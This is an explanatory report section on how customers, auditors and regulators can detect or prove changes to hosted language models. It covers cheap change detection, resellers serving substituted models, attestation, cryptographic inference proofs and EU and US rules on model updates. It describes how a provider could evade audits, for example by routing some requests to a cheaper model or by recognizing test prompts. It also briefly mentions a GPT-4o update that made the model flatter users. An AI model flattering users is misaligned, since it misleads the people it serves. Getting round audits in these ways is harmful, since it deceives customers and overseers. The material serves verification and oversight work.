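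The log-probability study supports only the conclusion that there was no large, sudden shift in how these OpenAI models responded to the letter "x" between June and December 2025. It could have missed a modest or gradual change, because each day's responses would have looked much like the previous day's. OpenAI could also have changed the models after the study ended, either before or while Ristea and Mavroudis collected their fingerprints between March and May 2026.

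### Detecting changes without log probabilities

Many endpoints don't provide log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints that uses only the first token of each answer. The method depends on finding "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

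A border input is useful because a low temperature exaggerates tiny differences between scores. Suppose two tokens are tied, no other token has a real chance, and an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to only 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that gave each answer about half the time now almost always gives the same one.

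Exact ties between a model's most likely answers should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them fairly common. To find them, the researchers send an endpoint many random one-token prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send up to five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer occurs. To check for a change later, they send each prompt three more times. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times 25% of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that it happens on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

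On a larger version of the earlier benchmark, the new method scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that relies on answers alone, Model Equality Testing adapted to run at temperature 0, reached 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. The new method costs more than log-probability tracking.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. A customer who kept requesting the old name would have received answers from a model about twice the size.

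Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to find new ones after every change. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first reasoning token wasn't visible. It also needs a low temperature, which customers can't set on GPT-6 Astra or recent Claude models. It may therefore be more useful for open-weight models than for the newest closed ones.

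### Resellers that may serve a different model

Some customers may never have had the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting how they obtain it, often in places where the developers don't offer it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

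A study conducted between September and December 2025 tested eight models from each of three popular services. It used LLMmap, a tool that asks a model a set of specially designed questions and finds the closest match in a list of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one being sold. For instance, the model that one service sold as GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

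The researchers also tested their tools on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of which secretly served the wrong model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the right model in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. These error rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches out of 24, so at least some of the resellers were probably serving something other than what they advertised.

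But LLMmap may have misidentified some of the substitutes. At two of the services, the model offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% on the same test, so a similarly small model could hardly have come so close to GPT-5. LLMmap can only identify models on its list, and the GLM match was a poor one. The endpoints may have been serving an unlisted model, or GPT-5 with different settings.

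Gemini 2.5 Flash had the reverse problem. LLMmap identified it correctly at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have saved money by turning off the real model's reasoning or sharply reducing it. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

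These differences also matter for research on AI safety. With one jailbreak, which reverses the characters in a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Gemini was safer than it was. The study covered only three services over a few months and can't establish whether their operators meant to deceive anyone. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

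### What these tests can miss

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change, so only Parasail could explain the alarm about its endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap test as a first alarm, followed by a more thorough investigation. The shop could monitor its assistant every hour and run its 720 refund questions only after an alarm. It could then learn whether the change had affected its customers, even if it never learned the cause.

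A monitor can also miss a change that affects only certain requests. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 applied to questions about frontier AI development, so the prompt "x" would presumably not have triggered it. A router that sends emotional messages to another model would be just as hard to detect with a neutral prompt. To find such changes, a tester has to guess which subjects are affected and write prompts about them.

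Faults that affect a random share of requests are also hard to detect, because averaging them with unaffected requests dilutes the change. According to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If such a fault moved log probabilities by 2 on the affected requests, it would move the daily average by 0.32, well below the threshold in the field study.

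A provider could hide a substitution by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this strategy, called randomized substitution, among the ways a provider might evade an audit. Suppose the cheaper model is right 80% of the time and the advertised one 90%. If the provider replaces the advertised model completely, a tester needs about 200 questions per run to detect the drop. If it sends only a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, average accuracy falls to 88%, and the tester needs about 3,800.

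Providers also control what a tester can see. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This raised the cost of tracking log probabilities from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still trivial. Testers face a much bigger obstacle when a model returns no log probabilities at all, as with GPT-6 Astra. They can still compare the text of the answers, but they need far more answers to detect a small change.

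A change is hardest to detect when the provider recognizes the test. Requests that send the letter "x" every hour from the same account are easy to spot, and the provider could keep sending them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistencies could appear elsewhere and being discovered would do more damage than an undisclosed update. That risk may deter an established company more than an anonymous reseller, which has less of a reputation to lose.

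Some tests are harder for a provider to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method for open-weight models that needs only one answer to each prompt from the provider. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester typically generates 100 more answers with a trusted local copy of the model and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the provider is running the same model, every rank should be equally likely. But the researchers did not try the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and the method can't be used on closed models because nobody outside the company has a copy.

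Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of test prompts, one public and one private. Anyone could run the public set and check the results. The tester would change the private set regularly and send it from varied accounts and locations so that it looks like ordinary traffic. If the public prompts showed no change but the private ones did, the provider might be treating the public prompts specially. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that no test of this kind can defeat a provider that has identified the prompts and tuned its model to answer them as before. Other people also can't check an alarm from the private set without seeing its prompts, and publishing them would reveal them to the provider.

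## Can a provider prove which model answered?

Even with secret test prompts, an outsider can only infer from the answers which model a provider is running. A provider that wants to be believed could attach evidence to every answer, and customers could check that evidence without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

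### Committing to a model

Suppose an auditor has approved the model behind the online shop's assistant, and the provider wants to show that the model hasn't changed. The provider could run the weights through a hash function and publish the result, a string of perhaps 64 characters. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the provider to those weights without revealing them.

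A system prompt needs more protection, because people could guess it. If the provider published the hash of "Be polite and keep answers short", a rival could hash likely prompts until one matched. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it, and keep the number secret. It can commit to its filters, settings and serving software in the same way, then hash all the commitments together to get one string for the served system.

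But a provider could publish the hash of one model and answer with another. A digital signature partly solves this. The developer signs each answer and the model's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A reseller that swapped in a cheaper model couldn't produce the developer's signature. The signature wouldn't reveal a developer's lie about its own model, however, because a signed receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to ..." (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

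### How a chip can attest to software

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter while it is working, provided the hardware does what its manufacturer promises. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm, and Nvidia makes GPUs with a similar mode. In attestation, the chip also signs a description of the software inside. For the shop's assistant, this could work as follows:

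1. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads. This software then hashes the weights and settings before using them. Together, these hashes are the server's measurement.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the new public key. It does this with a key that the manufacturer built in.
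4. The software uses its private key to sign each answer together with the customer's request.
5. The shop's computer checks both signatures and looks up the measurement in a public log of approved versions.

Ristea and Mavroudis compare the chip's report to the hash of a file, because any change to the measured configuration produces a different report.

The log stops the provider from showing auditors one version and giving a particular customer another. The provider can add entries, but can't remove or edit old ones without leaving evidence. In a simple design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody altered the tenth entry, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in the eleventh.

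### What Apple's servers prove

Apple uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers can run only code that Apple has signed. A separate security processor loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can change the list while the server is running. The model files have the same protection against tampering as the code.

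The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log can read it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but may take up to 90 days after the release enters the log to do so. A new version could therefore answer requests for three months before anyone outside Apple can examine it.

These checks prove that a server is running a release that Apple approved and logged. Apple designed them to protect people's data, and outsiders can learn much less from them about the model. Researchers can start a PCC release on their own Macs, but according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they get demonstration models, not the one that answers real requests. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer Apple's software to put their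 own questions to the real model. They ran benchmarks from December 2025 to early March 2026, and news of a new model came out in January. To check whether the model they were testing had changed, they repeated some of their requests and compared the answers, as they would have had to do with any other provider, and found no change.

It is also hard to connect a measurement to source code that people can read. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get a program with the same hash as the one in use. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither Apple nor Meta fully provides this for its private cloud. This gap mattered in a test by Dittmar and colleagues. In Apple's published code, the server checks the signature on a token that entitles a device to use PCC, but the live servers accepted tokens whose signatures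 the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so Apple had apparently left the check off. That check doesn't affect the model's answers, but a similar switch could turn off a safety filter.

Some parts of a PCC server can also change while it is running. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, lists a chapter of Apple's security guide on settings and downloaded files that manage a server's behaviour between restarts. If a measurement doesn't cover one of these settings, the server's behaviour can change without affecting the measurement. Users also aren't told whether PCC or the smaller model on their own device handled a request.

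### Who controls the chain

Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Apple comes close to this on its own servers, where it designs the chips, certifies the servers, signs the software and publishes the log. It has brought in a third-party observer to monitor how it inspects new servers, and Apple (2026) published a report by Ernst & Young on its controls over the system that prepares servers for PCC. But a customer who relies on these outside checks is trusting the observer and the accountants rather than verifying anything directly.

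Dividing control between companies would be safer. In 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. One dishonest vendor could not then fake a report alone. Google Cloud adds that the host machines' software is open source, and InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues security certificates, provides independent attestation. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during the summer.

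Attestation also depends on the chips withstanding attack. Song notes that customers have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into one server, so it prevents anyone from steering a chosen person's requests there. This protects privacy but would help less against a provider that wanted to lie about its model, because the provider has physical access to every server. A key extracted from one chip might let the provider sign false reports until someone revoked the key.

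The measurement can also miss an attack on the weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes one called Sleepy Pickles, which swaps a model's weights as the model loads, so a hash of the file on disk would still be correct.

### Proving the calculation

Cryptographic proofs don't require customers to trust a chip. They use the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider makes this claim:

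$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last number should be 50. A verifier can catch the error without redoing the multiplication by picking a random column of numbers, such as (1, 3), and multiplying both sides by it. The right side gives (85, 196). On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 3) into (23, 31), and the first matrix turns that into (85, 193). The results differ, so the claim is false. A choice such as (1, 0) would miss the error, but such a choice is very unlikely if the verifier picks from a huge range of numbers. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

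In this example, the verifier sees all the numbers. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar checks to numbers that the provider has committed to but not revealed, so the verifier learns that the calculation is correct without learning the weights.

Such proofs used to be extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate seems far too high because it assumes a separate proof for every token, when one proof can cover many. The comparison with zkLLM in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) is correct only if each zkLLM proof covers about 2,000 tokens.

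In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described these proofs as thousands of times slower than simply running the model. By November, two systems had brought the figure below 100. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release of one, FlashProve, for Help Net Security in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. According to Song, a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server needs to process the same text. Solberg, who developed the other system, Sable, puts its proofs at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model. Sable can prove a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Using Sable to prove even one request in a hundred would raise a provider's computing costs by 41% to 50%.

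Neither system both fully hides the weights and checks every part of a reply. FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. But Solberg reports that by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text. FlashProve can check a whole reply by a looser standard, but it doesn't verify the random draw of tokens or detect whether the provider cut the reply short. Sable checks every token, the draw and the stopping point, but it doesn't fully hide the weights and would leak those of a closed model after about 20,000 proofs.

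Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding varies on ordinary servers and leaves no single correct result to prove. This changes some answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions. On standard tests of two newer models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the usual ones. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to describe what customers get. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents another proof system, cautions that proving a standardized rerun doesn't show that an earlier run on ordinary software took place.

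Song's FlashProve-Next aims to prove what ordinary servers actually do. The provider commits to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, records the calculation, and proves a random sample of its blocks, allowing for rounding. If half the blocks are wrong, 20 random ones will all pass only about once in a million attempts. A dishonest provider could make many attempts in private, so by default Song's system checks 105 blocks in each of three groups. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would then be at most about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁴¹.

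A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also far from ready for the largest models. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with fewer samples.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

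A verifier who has the weights can run the model again, which takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. The verifier can also process a finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token, which *DiFR* estimates is often three to five times as efficient. Rerunning 1% of answers might therefore add only 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computing cost.

The verifier has to allow for rounding differences. In the TOPLOC method, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and the verifier checks whether a rerun gives nearly the same one. *From Models to Services* credits TOPLOC with detecting changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. *DiFR* disputes the claim about precision, reporting that TOPLOC's standard threshold misses small changes such as quantization. TOPLOC also can't show that the model wrote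 the text. A provider could produce an answer some other way, run the real model over it, and send a fingerprint that passes the check, though it would save little money because it would still have to run the real model.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods that *DiFR* introduces, closes this gap by having the provider and verifier share the seed that controls the random draws. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers. In the shop's case, the totals might be:

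| First action | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.30 | 2.80 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 1.40 | 2.75 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Deny request | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The verifier expects the assistant to look up the order. If the assistant escalated the case instead, the gap would be 0.05, which could be due to rounding. If it asked the customer to clarify, the gap would be 1.70, which rounding could hardly explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

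When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished models quantized to 4 bits from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest servers used different types of chip. For one model, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Spot checks work only if the provider can't tell in advance which answers the verifier will choose. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a design where the provider commits to its calculations as it answers and later has to prove them for the audited requests. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, an audit of 100 random requests would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

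| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chip maker's public key and a log of versions | Special hardware, engineering and key management | Attacks on the chip; unmeasured settings |
| FlashProve | Commitment and proof | 71–93 times the time to process the text | Whole-number model; sampling unchecked |
| Sable | Commitment and proof | 41–50 times inference | Whole-number model; leaks closed weights over time |
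| TOPLOC | Weights and fingerprints | One rerun per checked answer | Sampling unchecked |
| Token-DiFR | Weights and seed | One rerun per checked answer | Small changes on mixed hardware |

Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so someone else, such as an auditor with secure access, would have to rerun the model. Without the provider's help, customers have only black-box tests, such as the log-probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues.

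### Linking a safety evaluation to the live system

A hash could show whether a published safety evaluation still applies. The auditor would record the attested hashes that came with the test answers and print them in the report. Customers' software could then compare them with the hashes attached to each new answer, much as Apple's devices check a server against the log. Listing each part separately would help readers see which results are still valid:

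| Part | Hash in the safety report | Hash with today's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a41f… | a41f… |
| System prompt | 07c2… | 07c2… |
| Safety classifiers | 9be0… | d318… |
| Serving software | 55a7… | 55a7… |

Here the provider has replaced its safety classifiers since the evaluation. Findings about the model alone would still hold, but someone should repeat the tests of what the whole system refuses. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have had the same hash for their weights and different hashes for their safeguards. The 2026 audit of 13 companies' public documents found that no such link exists today.

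The auditor would have to decide which details to include in the hash. If it covered every difference between servers, the report might need to list more than a hundred approved configurations, judging by the fingerprints Ristea and Mavroudis collected from a single GPT-4o snapshot. If the hash left out too much, the provider could change something important without affecting it.

### A faulty system can pass

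Proving which model answered does not show that the model works well. Of the eight known changes to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a proof that covered only the weights would have revealed just the GPT-4o update. Users would have seen a new hash on the first day, but the hash would not have shown them that the model had started to flatter them. The deletion bug in Claude Code was in the harness, which a proof from the model's servers might not cover.

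One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sometimes stopped the serving software from choosing the most likely token. If attestation had covered that software, the chip would have signed for the faulty version, because Anthropic had installed that version. Rerunning answers on a separate, correct copy would have been more likely to expose the fault. In a simulation, Token-DiFR detected a bug that affected only 1% of tokens, though for one model it needed a more sensitive way of combining the evidence.

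A proof of the weights also wouldn't reveal a cut in reasoning effort. CoIn, another method in *From Models to Services*, checks how many hidden reasoning tokens the provider actually produced, so that customers don't pay for invented ones. Its reported success rate is as high as 94.7%, but it too needs the provider's cooperation.

### What customers can get in late 2026

The products now on sale mostly offer privacy. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a service that runs Cohere's models inside an attested TEE with Nvidia GPUs, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' prompts. The service includes much of the technology needed to prove which model is running, although Cohere advertises it as a way to protect data. Apple's PCC serves Apple's own features, and other companies can't build on it through an API. When Google launched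 Private AI Compute in November 2025, it said that an outside auditor had validated the design and that more attestation would follow.

Cryptographic proofs are at an earlier stage. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits requests to 16,000 tokens. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic tested on another company's open-weight model, not a feature of Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to attach a proof of the weights to answers from their main APIs.

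Cost is an obstacle, especially for cryptographic proofs, and hardware is an obstacle for attestation. Song points out that attestation with confidential GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google runs Private AI Compute on TPUs. Ristea and Mavroudis add that AI services lack the key-management systems they would need. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million proofs at the batch size in its benchmark. A popular service that proved every answer could use that up quickly. Common standards might reduce the engineering work, and a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance proposes one, OpenPCC, though OpenPCC's main purpose is again privacy.

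Providers may also be reluctant to offer proofs because doing so would make it harder to change a live system quietly. They could still make an urgent safety fix by adding a new version to the log, as Apple can, but everyone would be able to see the change.

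## What does the law require when a deployed model changes?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires providers to record every change to a live model in a public log. These laws mostly concern sensitive uses, such as hiring and medicine, or catastrophic risks, and they leave ordinary losses of quality to consumer law and contracts. Several of the most relevant rules haven't taken effect yet.

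### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The online shop's refund assistant is not on the list, but a program that ranks the shop's job applicants would be.

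The provider of such a program must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The program needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

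This definition isn't limited to changes in a model's weights. A new system prompt, a looser filter or a different default could count if it affected compliance. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses some harder cases. (CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies gave support or comments for the series.) In one case, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to reweight applicants' scores and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the program's accuracy. CERRE doesn't say whether either change is a substantial modification,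 because that depends on what the initial assessment covered.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines sort changes by layer, and its suggested list includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds. The proposal fits the wording of the definition.

### Changes planned in advance

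Because the definition excludes planned changes, a provider can avoid many new assessments by planning changes in advance. Suppose the first assessment of the job-screening program allows the provider to install newer language models as long as the program ranks at least 88% of test applications correctly and its accuracy for men and women differs by no more than two percentage points. A new model that scores 90% with a one-point gap would be within the plan, but one that scores 93% with a five-point gap would not, even though it is more accurate overall.

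CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A vague plan could cover almost anything. No outside body has to approve the plan for job-screening programs. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in most of the listed areas assess their own systems.

Article 43 also has a specific exemption for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This suits a program that adjusts itself as it processes new cases better than a hosted language model, because the provider of a hosted model usually trains a new version and then swaps it in. Such a provider would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned", whose scope is not yet clear.

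Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the second system was set up for the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The hospital's combined system has become riskier, even though it's possible that neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

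### What the customer must hear

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must tell deployers, among other things, what accuracy to expect, which changes the provider has planned in advance, and what maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

So the shop would learn which kinds of change to expect, but Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to notify it on the day each one takes effect. The instructions must be correct, however. If they state an accuracy of 90% and an update lowers it to 87%, the provider would need to revise them. If they state only "at least 85%", they are still correct, and the provider might not tell the shop about the drop.

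Ferrario and Hatherley make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that many permitted changes, such as retraining or a shift in performance for one group of people, trigger no new assessment but still affect how far users should rely on the system. The Act is designed to determine when a system needs another legal check, not when users need to change how they use it.

### The postponed dates

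None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the rule on repeat assessments, but that rule has little effect until the high-risk requirements apply.

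Systems already on the market are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the amendment's preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design stays the same.

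This rule may affect when providers update their systems. A provider could overhaul a job-screening program in November 2027 and keep the exemption, but the same overhaul in January 2028 would end it. After the deadline, providers will have a reason to avoid updating old systems, even when an update would improve them, or to describe their updates as minor.

### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

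According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep two sets of documents up to date. The first describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and providers must give it to regulators on request. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and it describes the model's capabilities and limitations. The online shop might receive some of this information if it builds its own assistant, but a person who uses ChatGPT directly would not. Providers of most openly licensed models are exempt.

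Under the European Commission's guidelines, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with an earlier draft, a model normally remains the same model in law when its provider updates it. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would therefore have required revised documents at most. Another company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A new system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach this threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

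Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping the earlier documents until ten years after the model goes on the market. A regulator investigating a change could therefore compare the old and new documents, which outside researchers usually can't do. But the *Model Documentation Form* specifies that authorities receive the information intended for them only when the EU's AI Office requests it, so the office would first need a reason to ask.

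The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most powerful models. Signatories agree to update their risk report to the AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. These examples concern models that become more capable and so perhaps more dangerous. A provider that made its model worse at ordinary work would probably not have to report the change.

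### When a filter decides what is legal

Compliance with one new EU rule can depend on a system's filters and other safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system for that purpose, and can also break it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, prompt design and content filters as possible safeguards.

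A provider that weakened an image filter could therefore make a lawful service unlawful without changing the model's weights. But the ban does not require the provider to announce the change, and a regulator would still have to establish which system produced the images. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this difficulty in the case of Grok, which, according to reports in late December 2025, could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. It was still unclear which version had produced the images and which was supposed to have fixed the problem.

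### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks.

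SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to these large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer could count changes to system prompts and filters as substantial, but the law does not expressly require it to.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework, not its model. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the law when they summarize it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system.

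Large developers still have to follow the frameworks they publish, so removing a filter could violate the law if, for example, the framework relies on that filter to prevent help with biological weapons. A prompt that shortens answers or a lower default for reasoning effort would rarely matter legally, because neither has much to do with catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The duty to report depends on what happened, not on which part of the system changed. A developer would have to report a critical incident caused by a new system prompt, but not a new prompt that only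 made the model worse at programming.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find a change that customers never heard about. But an annual audit could come many months after the change, and the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 lasted only about three days.

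### Approval in advance for medical devices

US medical-device law has a more developed system for planned updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Seeking one each time would be impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

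The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier form of this approach, which combined a list of expected changes, a procedure for making them, and monitoring of the device in real use.

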